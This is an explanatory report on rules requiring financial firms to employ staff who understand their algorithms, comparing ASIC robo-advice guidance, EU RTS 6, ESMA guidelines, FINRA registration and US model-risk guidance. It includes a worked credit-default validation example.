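# Rules That Require Firms to Employ People Who Understand Their Algorithms

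## Why regulators ask firms to employ people who understand their algorithms

Banks use algorithms to estimate whether a borrower will repay, trading firms use them to place orders, and advice firms use them to recommend investments. Regulators cannot inspect every such algorithm, so some require or expect each firm to employ people who understand the algorithms it uses. Such a requirement or expectation is a comprehension duty, and the employees a firm relies on to meet it are its comprehension staff. The main examples, all from finance, are American guidance on banks' models, Australian guidance on robo-advice (financial advice that software generates without a human adviser) and European rules on algorithmic trading. It is an open question whether such duties produce real oversight or only the appearance of it.

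### Too few inspectors, too little access

Regulators know little about the algorithms in the firms they supervise. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Of the 120 that answered a question about data, 24% collect figures on how far the industry has adopted AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Only 16% collect data on the risks and governance of the models. An examiner may still study a bank's credit model during a visit, but people who could do that are scarce too. S&P Global, a financial information company, cites a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors in which 54% reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. These are self-reports, and an authority that wants a bigger budget has some reason to say it lacks skills.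 The shortage also extends beyond finance. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and in February 2026 members of parliament heard that lack of resources was the greatest hurdle to regulating it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

More inspectors would solve only part of the problem, because the algorithms run on the firms' machines and the firms keep changing them. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* is an interview study of how British firms apply RTS 6, the European Union's detailed rules on algorithmic trading. It argues that supervisors lack the resources to scrutinise firms' trading systems fully, so the rules rely on senior managers and control functions inside the firm instead of constant outside supervision. The quality of the oversight therefore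 depends heavily on whom the firm recruits, how it trains them and where it puts them in the organisation.

Algorithms differ too much for regulators to rely on fixed technical rules. A rule precise enough to govern a credit model would make no sense for a trading algorithm, and would probably go out of date. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation of AI, which requires firms to find and manage their own risks but lets them choose how. They compare this to a leash, and concede that a leash protects nobody unless a human keeps a firm grip on the handle. A comprehension duty is meant to ensure that the person in charge of an algorithm understands it.

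Employing people who understand the algorithms also settles who is to blame. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should answer for AI, regulators' most common answer was that the regulated firm had primary responsibility. 38% of regulators said this, compared with 18% of financial firms. Most regulators would find it hard to hold a firm responsible for a system that nobody in the firm could explain. World Bank staff, writing about developing economies in the same volume, say it is essential for supervisors to ensure that financial institutions understand their own AI applications.

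The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes supervision as a principal–agent problem, in which the supervisor (the principal) uses penalties and rewards to make the bank (the agent) act in society's interest. With AI, the bank must in turn control a system that does not respond to fines or lost bonuses. The Centre also argues that banks generally cannot explain how their AI reaches decisions. That claim is too sweeping for a credit scorecard with a dozen variables, but it is a serious point about machine learning. If incentives work only on people, the people between the regulator and the algorithm matter more, but it is less certain that they can do the job because they may not be able to explain the algorithm's decisions.

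The other doubt concerns harms that no single firm causes. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review* that a review by Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, raises the possibility that autonomous systems will create harms that supervising firms one by one cannot capture. A duty to understand algorithms also applies to each firm separately, so an employee may understand one bank's model perfectly and still have no way to see that forty other banks' models will sell the same asset at the same moment.

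### Opaque models and the people who check them

A model is opaque when people cannot readily trace its outputs to reasons. Secrecy can make a model opaque, as when a supplier will not show its code to the bank that buys the model. So can technical complexity, as when hundreds of simple rules interact. Training can also make a model opaque, because a machine-learning model extracts patterns from data and no one writes down the rule behind a particular output. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese regards this last kind of opacity as intrinsic to the technique. The distinction matters for a staffing rule because a contract can end secrecy and patient study can reduce complexity, but opacity from training may persist even for someone who has all the code and every number in the model.

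In model validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use. Validators of a credit model might ask why the builders chose certain variables, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and keep watching in case a recession changes the pattern. Validation is narrower than understanding in general because it examines a specific model in its intended use, and it should end in a judgment that the firm can act on.

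Financial firms commonly divide this work among three lines of defence. The first is the business units that build or use the model, such as a trading desk. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which check the business units. The third is internal audit, which generally assesses whether that checking is rigorous but does not repeat it. Staff who understand the algorithms may work in any of the three. Regulators put much of their hope in the second line, although the people who know a model best usually work for the business unit that built it or for another company.

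This last possibility requires a distinction between the developer, the firm that builds a model, and the deployer, the firm that uses it. One company can be both, but 63% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey run workflows built on other companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their needs. In finance the comprehension duty usually falls on the deployer, which holds the licence and deals with the customer but is likely to know less about the model than the developer does. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial markets regulator, gives an example in its guidance on robo-advice, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). If an advice firm hires another company to build its software, the advice firm is responsible for the advice and should understand the rationale, risks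 and rules behind the algorithm, while the company that wrote the algorithm needs no licence.

### Disclosure, outside audit and human approval

Regulators have other tools for algorithms they cannot inspect, and people can easily mistake the benefits of one of these tools for benefits of requiring firms to employ staff who understand their algorithms.

Disclosure leaves customers to protect themselves using the information they are given, for instance that software produced a recommendation and considered only part of their finances. Under a comprehension duty, customers don't have to read or do anything, because regulators assume that someone with more knowledge and time will examine the algorithm on their behalf.

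An outside audit brings in an expert, but only at intervals, to examine what the firm produces. Comprehension staff have the great advantage of being present when the firm changes a model between audits, but they depend on the firm for their salaries and promotions. The two tools work better together, since an auditor needs someone in the firm who can explain the model, and the staff may speak more freely if they know an auditor will come.

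People who speak of a "human in the loop" most often mean someone who approves each decision. A loan officer who signs every refusal may know the applicants' files thoroughly without knowing anything about the model that scored them. Comprehension staff study the model itself and may never see most of its decisions. ASIC, for example, expects a suitably qualified person to check the algorithm by reviewing a sample of its advice, so most customers' advice is not reviewed. In high-speed trading, orders are placed too quickly for anyone to approve each one.

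### Binding law and supervisory guidance

Some of the best-known rules on employing people who understand a firm's algorithms are law, while others are guidance, in which a supervisor describes good practice without creating a new obligation. The verbs usually show which is which. For example, under *General organisational requirements*, the opening chapter of RTS 6, an investment firm "shall employ" enough staff with the necessary skills and technical knowledge, so a firm that does not do so breaks the law.

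ASIC is unusually explicit about its wording. It uses "must" for legal obligations, and "expect" or "should" for how it thinks firms would generally meet them. It uses "should" and "expect" in its passage on people who understand the algorithms. The underlying legal obligation is a statutory duty to have adequate human resources, and a firm may try to show that it meets this duty by other means. A firm that simply ignores the expectation makes further inquiries from ASIC more likely.

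American guidance has the least force. In the CFPB's *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, five federal agencies announced that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not take enforcement actions based on it. The Federal Reserve then turned the statement into a formal rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and goes further. In it, the agencies promise not even to criticise a bank for failing to comply, though they reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

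Where a firm had no staff who understood its algorithms and no legal duty to employ any, its failure shows that the guidance was weak, but we can infer little from it about what a binding rule would have achieved.

### Five conditions

A rule requiring firms to employ people who understand their algorithms protects the public only if five conditions all hold, and each can fail in a recognisable way.

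- Understandability: a person can understand the model. Where this fails, able analysts study the model for months and still cannot say when it will go wrong.
- Competence: the firm's staff do understand it. In a firm without competence, the responsible employee has read the supplier's brochure, and everyone who knows the model works for the supplier.
- Independence: the staff are free to object. A reviewer lacks this freedom if the head of the trading desk sets the reviewer's bonus.
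- Authority: their objections change decisions. Without it the firm thanks the reviewer, files the memo and launches the model on the planned date.
- Verifiability: an outsider can check all this. If not, a regulator receives the same organisation chart and the same signed report from a firm with working checks as from a firm with none.

Three of these are already part of banking supervision. American supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who bring about appropriate changes to a model. According to the Federal Reserve, they need expertise (competence), independence, and the standing and influence to effect change (authority). The definition assumes that an expert can understand the model, and it does not cover how anyone outside the bank would know that the challenge took place.

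Verifiability serves a different purpose from the other four conditions. A firm with an intelligible model and capable, free and influential staff will catch some harmful models even if no regulator learns that it meets these conditions. But the regulator adopted the duty because it could not examine the models itself. If it cannot tell a working function from a nominal one, it has no sound basis for relying on either, and firms that spend money on a working one gain nothing over firms that do not.

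Suppose that each of the five conditions holds in a given firm with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two firms in three would lack at least one. If a strict hiring rule made competence certain and changed nothing else, the probability would rise only to about 0.41.

The 0.8 is invented, and the conditions are not independent. If the same firms did well on everything, because good management produces all five conditions, then all five could hold in as many as 80% of firms. If different firms failed on different conditions, the share could in principle drop to zero. Each pattern is plausible for some of the conditions. A firm that pays for excellent validators probably also listens to them, so competence and authority are likely to occur together. Competence and independence can conflict, because the people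 who know a model best are often those who built it and want to see it used. Competence also depends on understandability, since hiring doesn't help if nobody can understand the model.

### A test of real oversight

Real oversight occurs when a firm changes, restricts or stops a harmful model because someone inside the firm understood it. A perceptive memo that changes nothing does not count. Neither does a firm withdrawing a lending model because a newspaper exposed it, or an automatic limit halting a trading algorithm that no one had examined. In those two cases, the staff employed to understand the models did not cause the outcome. Oversight is real if the firm would have acted differently, or at a different time, without the person who understood the model.

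In ceremonial compliance, a firm adopts the structure a rule requires but makes the same decisions as before. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from effective compliance. If a firm's staff have never stopped a model, they may have no real influence, or no model may have deserved stopping. Builders may also have dropped their worst ideas early because they knew a competent colleague would read the design. That counts as effective compliance, because someone's understanding kept a harmful model out of use, but it leaves almost no trace in the records. The number of rejected models is therefore poor evidence of whether compliance is ceremonial. Cases in which a model did harm are more informative, because an investigator can ask who in the firm understood the danger beforehand, whom they told, and what the firm did next.

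## What the rules for robo-advice and algorithmic trading require

Rules on robo-advice and algorithmic trading differ on who in the firm must understand the algorithm and what that person can do if it looks dangerous. The Australian regulator's Regulatory Guide 255 is the easiest to satisfy, since a small firm may need only one person who understands the algorithm. The European Union's RTS 6 is binding and gives compliance staff some power over trading.

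### The people an Australian advice firm needs

ASIC expects a robo-advice firm to have at least one person with a "general understanding" of the technology and algorithms it uses. People in the firm should understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, but nobody has to be able to read the code. For a tool that sorts customers into one of four investment portfolios based on a questionnaire, the rules would be which answers lead to each portfolio. The rationale would be why a customer thirty years from retirement gets more shares than one who retires in three. One risk is that the questionnaire has no question about mortgages, so the tool recommends investing money that customers should use to pay off debt. An employee could know all this and still miss a coding error that puts customers in the wrong portfolio.

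ASIC also expects firms to have at least one person who can thoroughly review the sampled advice and judge whether it complies with the law. This skill covers some of that gap, because a good reviewer can catch a coding error from its results without knowing the cause. Reviewers should use their judgement rather than treat the review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. They should review often at first, and more closely whenever the firm changes the algorithm.

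These expectations rest on legal duties in Australia's Corporations Act, and ASIC uses the word "must" only for such duties. A firm with a financial services licence must have adequate financial, technological and human resources (section 912A(1)(d)), maintain the competence to provide its services (section 912A(1)(e)) and keep adequate risk management systems (section 912A(1)(h)). These provisions do not mention algorithms, so a firm where nobody understands the algorithm breaks the law only if this makes its resources, competence or risk management inadequate. Firms supervised by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, including banks, are generally exempt from the duties on resources and risk management, but a bank that offers robo-advice must still be competent to provide it.

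ASIC does not require anyone to have a qualification in software, but it is stricter about knowledge of financial advice. Human advisers in Australia generally need to have a degree, pass an exam and complete a professional year. Software cannot meet these standards, so ASIC requires at least one "responsible manager", a person who makes significant day-to-day decisions about the licensed business, to meet them.

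A firm may outsource the review of its advice and the work on its algorithms, but ASIC still expects people inside the business to understand both. It also expects the firm to choose its suppliers carefully and monitor their performance.

ASIC expects a firm to document the purpose, scope and design of each algorithm, with decision trees where relevant, and to have a written test strategy with test cases and results. The firm should test an algorithm before the first client receives advice and regularly afterwards, and should be able to describe any change made in the past seven years. It should also have controls to suspend advice if it finds an error that is likely to cost clients money or break the law, and should not resume until it has fixed the error. The firm may also be legally required to notify ASIC of such an error within 30 days.

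ASIC does not specify who decides to suspend the advice. It expects an internal sign-off process but does not say who signs off, and its passage on staff does not give the person who understands the algorithm the right to stop it. For independence, ASIC relies on the general duty to manage conflicts of interest. It can check competence early, when a firm applies for a licence, because it may ask which staff will understand the algorithms and review the advice.

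ASIC last amended *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) in March 2022. Neither that update nor the one in 2021 changed the paragraphs on staff, and in September 2026 ASIC's web page for the guide still listed the August 2016 document. An Australian firm that gives advice through a language model in 2026 therefore relies on guidance whose main example of documentation is a decision tree.

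### One person in both roles

Paul Resnik, a co-founder of the risk-profiling company FinaMetrica, criticised the guide in the week it came out. In Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate* (2016), he called the guide's operational standards "quite low" because a firm needs only one person who understands the algorithm and one who can review the advice, and the two can be the same person. This reading is correct, since ASIC notes that the two "do not need to be the same people", which implies that they may be.

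FinaMetrica sold tools for measuring clients' risk tolerance, including to robo-advice firms. Resnik also complained that ASIC had hardly discussed standards for knowing the client, the part of the process that FinaMetrica's products serve. Stricter standards there would probably have helped its sales, which is a reason to discount Resnik's opinion of how high the standards should be. The point about one person still holds, regardless of who makes it.

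ASIC reasonably treats one person as a minimum and states that the size and complexity of the business will affect how many people it needs. In a start-up with four portfolios and a few hundred customers, one able person might well be enough. However, ASIC gives no threshold and no example of a firm that needs two people or ten. A growing firm has to decide when one person is no longer enough, and a supervisor who disagrees has no figure to cite.

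An algorithm's complexity is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. A simple algorithm with one wrong assumption can give the same bad advice to every customer, and robo-advice makes it easy for even a tiny firm to have many customers. In its passage on insurance, ASIC tells firms to consider the potential for widespread loss from a flawed algorithm.

Someone who fills both roles may also be reviewing the output of an algorithm they designed, and is likely to repeat their design mistakes in the review. If that person resigns, the firm has nobody in either role. A recital to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the full text of RTS 6, addresses this danger by stating that a trading firm's governance should ensure "reduced dependency on a single person or unit". The scaling clause therefore defends ASIC's approach well for large firms and very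 small ones, but poorly for a small firm with many customers.

### Compliance staff at European trading firms

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading systems and algorithms operate. They must also be in "continuous contact" with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge.

Article 3, which covers the wider workforce, requires the firm to employ enough people with the skills to manage its algorithms and with sufficient technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies and the firm's legal obligations. The firm itself specifies the necessary skills, and may hire people who have them or train people who don't. It must also evaluate those skills regularly.

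This division of labour is sensible, because few people know both the law on market abuse and the code of a trading system. Suppose a compliance officer gets an alert that an algorithm has placed and cancelled thousands of orders in a minute. The officer can ask the developer whether the strategy was meant to do that, but needs to know enough to ask the right question and to notice if the answer makes no sense. If the officer's general understanding is weak, continuous contact may give compliance only the trading desk's account of its own algorithm.

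Compliance staff also have some power under RTS 6. Every firm must have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to it or contact with the people who do, and in the second case those people decide whether to use it. Under Article 3, risk and compliance staff must also have "sufficient authority to challenge" those responsible for the trading when it causes disorderly conditions or raises suspicions of market abuse.

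This authority to challenge falls short of a veto, and it applies when trading already looks wrong. A person designated by senior management decides whether to launch or substantially update an algorithm, and *General organisational requirements* does not require that person to come from risk or compliance. RTS 6 does more for independence by requiring firms to separate their trading desks from their control functions. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must monitor it in real time.

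The risk management function must also write an annual report validating the firm's algorithms, with help from staff who have the technical knowledge. Internal audit, if the firm has one, audits the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies identified in the report. In another recital, the European Commission states that this self-assessment should give the firm a "full understanding" of its trading algorithms. Recitals explain a regulation's purpose but do not themselves create duties, so the binding standard is still "general" understanding for compliance staff and "sufficient" knowledge for technical staff.

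### Bought-in algorithms and the 2026 briefing

Many trading firms buy their algorithms. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, they remain fully responsible for meeting the regulation and must have the "sufficient knowledge and the necessary documentation" to do so. The supplier has no matching duty to provide either. FIA (2020), the futures industry's trade association, noted that rules such as RTS 6 were leading firms to ask for more detailed information from suppliers who may not be subject to the same regulations. A large bank can probably insist on getting this information, but a small firm may have to accept what the supplier offers.

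The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, returned to this problem in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. ESMA tells firms to write contracts that let them see the data, test documents and records of an outsourced algorithm. Firms should also be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. These powers would let a firm's own staff act on what they understand. The briefing does not bind firms or national supervisors, and it does not change the text of RTS 6.

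ESMA applies RTS 6 to AI, although RTS 6 does not mention AI and trading algorithms currently fall outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to understand how the algorithms operate. From this, ESMA concludes that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. On this reading, the duty to employ people who understand the algorithms also limits which models a firm may use.

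The conclusion follows only if a general understanding of an algorithm includes the reasons for its outputs. A compliance officer who knows that a neural network predicts the next minute's prices, what data the developers trained it on and what limits apply to its orders could plausibly claim to meet Article 2, even without being able to explain any of its trades. ESMA does not define "explainable", so a firm cannot tell whether this officer knows enough. The law firm Linklaters reports in its summary of the briefing that firms should be able to explain how AI affects decisions, but leaves out that the algorithms themselves should be explainable. A trading firm that relied on the summary might conclude that it needed better explanations, when ESMA may have meant that it needed a simpler model.

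Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and Better Regulation's *IT outsourcing and procurement* lists Article 4 as in force there. According to Lewis's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the Financial Conduct Authority's 2025 review of ten trading firms created no new rules but found that technical knowledge in compliance teams varied. The British text may still change. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a proposal to transfer provisions of RTS 7, a sister regulation for trading venues, into the authority's rulebook.

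### The same words in European advice guidelines

A separate text, ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), covers how European firms that give robo-advice should match customers with suitable investments. Parts of it are almost identical to ASIC's guide. ESMA wants certain staff to understand the "rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms underpinning the digital advice", a phrase also found in ASIC's guide. The two lists of expectations for testing also match closely, and both include the point that decision trees should form part of the documentation where relevant.

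ASIC probably wrote the words first. Its guide dates from August 2016, and ESMA's *Final Report* (2022) records that ESMA broadened its guidelines in May 2018 to take account of robo-advice. ESMA's defined term is "robo-advice", but in this passage it uses ASIC's term, "digital advice". ESMA most likely borrowed the wording from ASIC, although both regulators could have drawn on a common source.

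The ASIC and ESMA rules share some phrases, but their small differences matter more. ASIC wants someone in the business to understand the algorithms, whereas ESMA expects this of staff "involved in the activities related to the definition of these tools", meaning the people who design them. ESMA also expects those staff to be able to review the advice, while ASIC lets the firm assign the two tasks to different people. ESMA sets no minimum number of people and does not excuse anyone from understanding the code.

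ESMA's version demands more than ASIC's of a firm that builds its own tool, because everyone who helps to define the tool needs both skills. It may demand less of a firm that buys a finished tool, because the people who defined that tool work for the supplier, and a passage about the firm's own designers may apply to nobody. ESMA does expect such a firm to have controls that ensure the tool is fit for purpose, and any staff who check compliance with the suitability rules must have the skills for that role. But ASIC addresses bought tools directly and expects people inside the firm to understand them.

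The guidelines fall between ASIC's guidance and RTS 6 in legal force. The EU regulation that governs ESMA requires national authorities and firms to "make every effort to comply" with them. Each authority must tell ESMA whether it complies and, if not, why. Firms do not have to report whether they comply. As in Australia, the guidelines supplement binding law, which requires firms to have staff with adequate skills, knowledge and expertise.

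### An examination for designers

The American rule on trading algorithms also concentrates on designers, but it makes them pass an examination. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), American brokers' self-regulatory body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The rule, which the SEC (2016) approved, covers everyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and everyone who supervises that work day to day. They must register as securities traders, complete continuing education and pass the qualifying examination, which is the Series 57 according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016).

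FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and how the code carries it out, well enough to judge whether the design meets both legal and business aims. If a head trader describes a strategy to a lead developer, whose team then writes the program, both the trader and the lead developer must register. The junior developers need not, because FINRA expects a competent lead developer to guide their work. If the firm later changes the strategy's benchmark index, a registered person must be responsible for the change, but switching to another data supplier generally does not count as a significant change.

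The SEC describes the examination as setting the same minimum standard of knowledge about securities rules that ordinary traders must meet. The examination does not test whether candidates understand their algorithms. FINRA seems to have assumed that designers already have that understanding and need to learn the law. Article 2 of RTS 6, by contrast, is for compliance staff, who know the law but need to learn about the algorithms. FINRA's assumption is reasonable for a program that someone wrote line by line, but much weaker for machine learning, because the person who designed the training may not know what pattern the model found.

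Algorithms bought from suppliers are a problem here too. If a supplier designed the algorithm and the broker has not significantly modified it, nobody at the broker has to register as its designer. The person who monitors its performance must register, but may know little about it beyond what the examination covers. If the broker commissions a custom-built algorithm, the employee who directs the supplier must register. The rule does not cover robo-advice tools that recommend portfolios without placing orders.

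Registration gives designers no power to refuse a strategy, and they are hardly independent, since they build it. The rule does better on verifiability, because an outsider can more easily check whether a named person has passed an examination than whether a firm's compliance staff have the general understanding it says they have. According to ThinkAdvisor, the rule is meant to ensure that designers are qualified and easy to identify, so that they can be held accountable for any harm. The proposal drew a single comment letter, which supported it, so the industry probably did not expect the rule to cost much.

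| Text | Who must understand | What | How deeply | With what power | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC, Regulatory Guide 255 | At least one person in the firm, and at least one who can review advice (possibly the same person) | The technology and algorithms; the quality and legality of the advice | General understanding of rationale, risks and rules; no need to read code | None specified for these people; the firm should be able to suspend advice | No, but statutory duties on resources, competence and risk management lie behind it |
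| RTS 6, Article 2 | Compliance staff | How the trading systems and algorithms operate | At least a general understanding, plus continuous contact with technical experts | Access to the kill function, or contact with those who have it | Yes |
| RTS 6, Article 3 | A sufficient number of staff, including risk and compliance staff | Systems, testing, trading strategies and legal obligations | Sufficient knowledge, with skills that the firm specifies | Risk and compliance staff may challenge traders over disorderly trading or suspected abuse | Yes |
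| RTS 6, Article 4 | The firm | Bought-in or outsourced software and hardware | Enough to meet its obligations, with documentation | None specified | Yes |
| ESMA, suitability guidelines | Staff who help to define automated advice tools | The technology, the algorithms and the advice | Appropriate understanding, including rationale, risks and rules | None specified for these people; the firm should have procedures for dealing with errors, such as suspending advice | Partly: firms must make every effort to comply |
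| FINRA registration rule | People primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying trading algorithms, and their day-to-day supervisors | Securities rules; knowledge of the strategy and code is assumed | The same examination standard as for ordinary traders | None specified | Yes |

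## Bank model validation under SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

From 2011 to 2026, American supervisors expected banks to have some people build a model, others check it, and internal auditors review the checking. These expectations were set out in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, less demanding text that leaves out generative AI.

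### What counts as a model and how it can go wrong

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model of loan defaults, for example, uses data such as income and payment history to calculate a borrower's probability of default. A method based on expert judgement also counts if its output is quantitative. The definition fits language models poorly because they can produce output, such as a letter to a customer, that is not an estimate.

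Model risk is the danger of bad decisions based on a model, and the agencies gave two main reasons for it. The model may contain fundamental errors, such as faulty data, a wrong assumption or a coding mistake, or the bank may misuse a sound model, for instance by applying a model of mortgage borrowers to credit-card customers. Misuse can also happen without any decision by the bank, when its customers or the market change but the model stays the same. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds misunderstanding of a model's limitations and assumptions to this second kind of risk.

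SR 11-7 calls for validators who know both modelling and the line of business that uses the model, because an expert who knows only the code may find an error in the model but miss that the business is misusing it.

### Why effective challenge takes several people

SR 11-7's guiding principle is effective challenge, the informed and objective criticism that gets a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence.

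Validators have a stronger incentive to find faults when they work separately from developers and when the bank bases validators' pay on how good and how critical their reviews are. Validators should generally neither build nor use the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The agencies did not treat this separation as an end in itself, and accepted that developers and users might do some validation work best, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

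To be competent, validators need technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the model's intended use. They should talk to the developer, but cannot treat the developer as objective or as their only source.

Influence determines whether the bank acts on what validators find. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to raise problems with more senior people, and they should report to someone with enough stature to get the problems fixed. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. Such cases are better evidence of influence than an organisation chart, although a low count proves little.

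People who use a model also notice its faults, but the agencies warned that users are less likely to challenge results that favour them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many.

The agencies set no minimum number of staff, but one knowledgeable employee could not fill every role. Someone builds the model and someone else validates it. Risk-control staff should have authority to restrict its use. Internal auditors judge whether the validators are objective, competent and well placed in the organisation, so the auditors also need to know something about modelling. Auditors who help with validation should not take part in that assessment. Even a small bank that builds its own models would therefore need at least three people with some understanding of them.

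A bank that outsources modeling work still needs some employees who understand the models, though fewer. A smaller bank that buys its models may not need developers, but it should still validate its own use of them. If it hires outside validators, someone inside the bank should be able to understand and evaluate their results. The agencies also considered it very important for banks to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house, in case a contract ended or a vendor went out of business.

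### Validating a credit-default model

Suppose a bank has built a model to estimate the probability that a personal-loan customer will default within a year. Its developers built it using data on loans from 2021 to 2023, nearly all made at branches. The bank now makes half of its personal loans through a phone app and wants to use the model for all its personal loans. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow SR 11-7.

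The validator receives the data, the code, the developers' test results and a statement of the model's purpose. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, what its limitations are and which assumptions matter most.

Validation has three parts: evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To evaluate conceptual soundness, the validator examines the design, including why the developers chose each variable and whether the customers in their data resemble the bank's current ones. Here, the data contain hardly any app customers, which is a concern. The validator also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. Raising one applicant's stated income from $40,000 to $42,000 cuts the predicted probability of default from 10% to 5%. Such a large drop suggests that the model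 is unstable, and it makes the accuracy of the income figure very important.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. The validator back-tests the model by running it on 10,000 loans from 2024, a year the developers did not use, and comparing its predictions with the defaults the bank recorded over the following twelve months.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Range expected from chance | Observed defaults |
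|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 38 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 45–75 | 66 |
| C | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 81–119 | 128 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 81–119 | 168 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 267–333 | 400 |

For *n* loans with a predicted default rate *p*, the range is *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)). If the predictions were right and customers defaulted independently, the observed number of defaults would fall within this range about 95% of the time. Bands A and B pass, while C and D fail.

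The model does rank customers correctly, since the observed default rate rises from just under 1% in band A to almost 17% in band D. A validator who tested only the ranking would have passed the model. SR 11-7 recommends a range of tests for this reason.

A recession could explain the excess defaults even if the model is sound, because many customers default together in a recession. The validator therefore splits the 3,000 loans in bands C and D by where the customer applied. Branches and the app each account for 1,500 loans and 100 predicted defaults, but 106 branch customers defaulted and 190 app customers did. A recession would probably have hit both groups. The validator then learns that branch staff check payslips, while the app accepts whatever income the applicant types in. The model works tolerably well for branch loans, but using it for app loans would be a misuse.

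If the bank earns $700 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, the model implies a profit of $130,000 on band D, but the observed defaults imply a loss of about $258,000.

Under SR 11-7, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model, the bank should reject it. Here the validator could recommend approving the model for branch loans once the developers have dealt with the instability, and blocking it for app loans until the app verifies income. The head of lending, who has promised the board a launch date, may object. The outcome then depends on whether the validator's superior has the stature to insist and whether risk-control staff can restrict the model.

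Ongoing monitoring begins at launch. The bank checks that the data and code still work as designed, compares the model's results with a benchmark such as credit-bureau data, and watches for changes in its customers. It also analyses overrides, cases where loan officers depart from the model's output. If officers override the model often, or consistently improve on it, the model probably needs revision. Since a one-year default rate takes a year to observe, the bank should also track early warnings, such as missed first payments. SR 11-7 calls for a review of each model at least once a year.

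Even a good validator cannot learn from such tests whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid, because they never received a loan. The failure in this example was also easy to explain, because a person could trace it to a single variable. With an opaque model, the validator could have run the same back-test and found the same 400 defaults, but would have struggled to explain them or predict where else the model would fail.

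### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. The great majority of American banks have less than $30 billion in assets, although the few with more hold most of the industry's assets.

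The agencies have promised not to criticise banks of any size for not complying with the guidance. To criticise the bank in the example for having no validator, an examiner would need evidence that it had broken the law or engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No general rule; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
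| Supports for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Validators' pay | Should support critical, unbiased review | Not mentioned |
| Power over models | Validators can challenge and escalate; control staff can restrict use | Experts have the standing to effect change; no function has express authority to restrict use |
| Use before validation | If prior validation is not feasible, with compensating controls | Possible in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
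| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Bought-in models | Keep as much knowledge in-house as possible | Develop an understanding of the model; insiders or outsiders may validate it |

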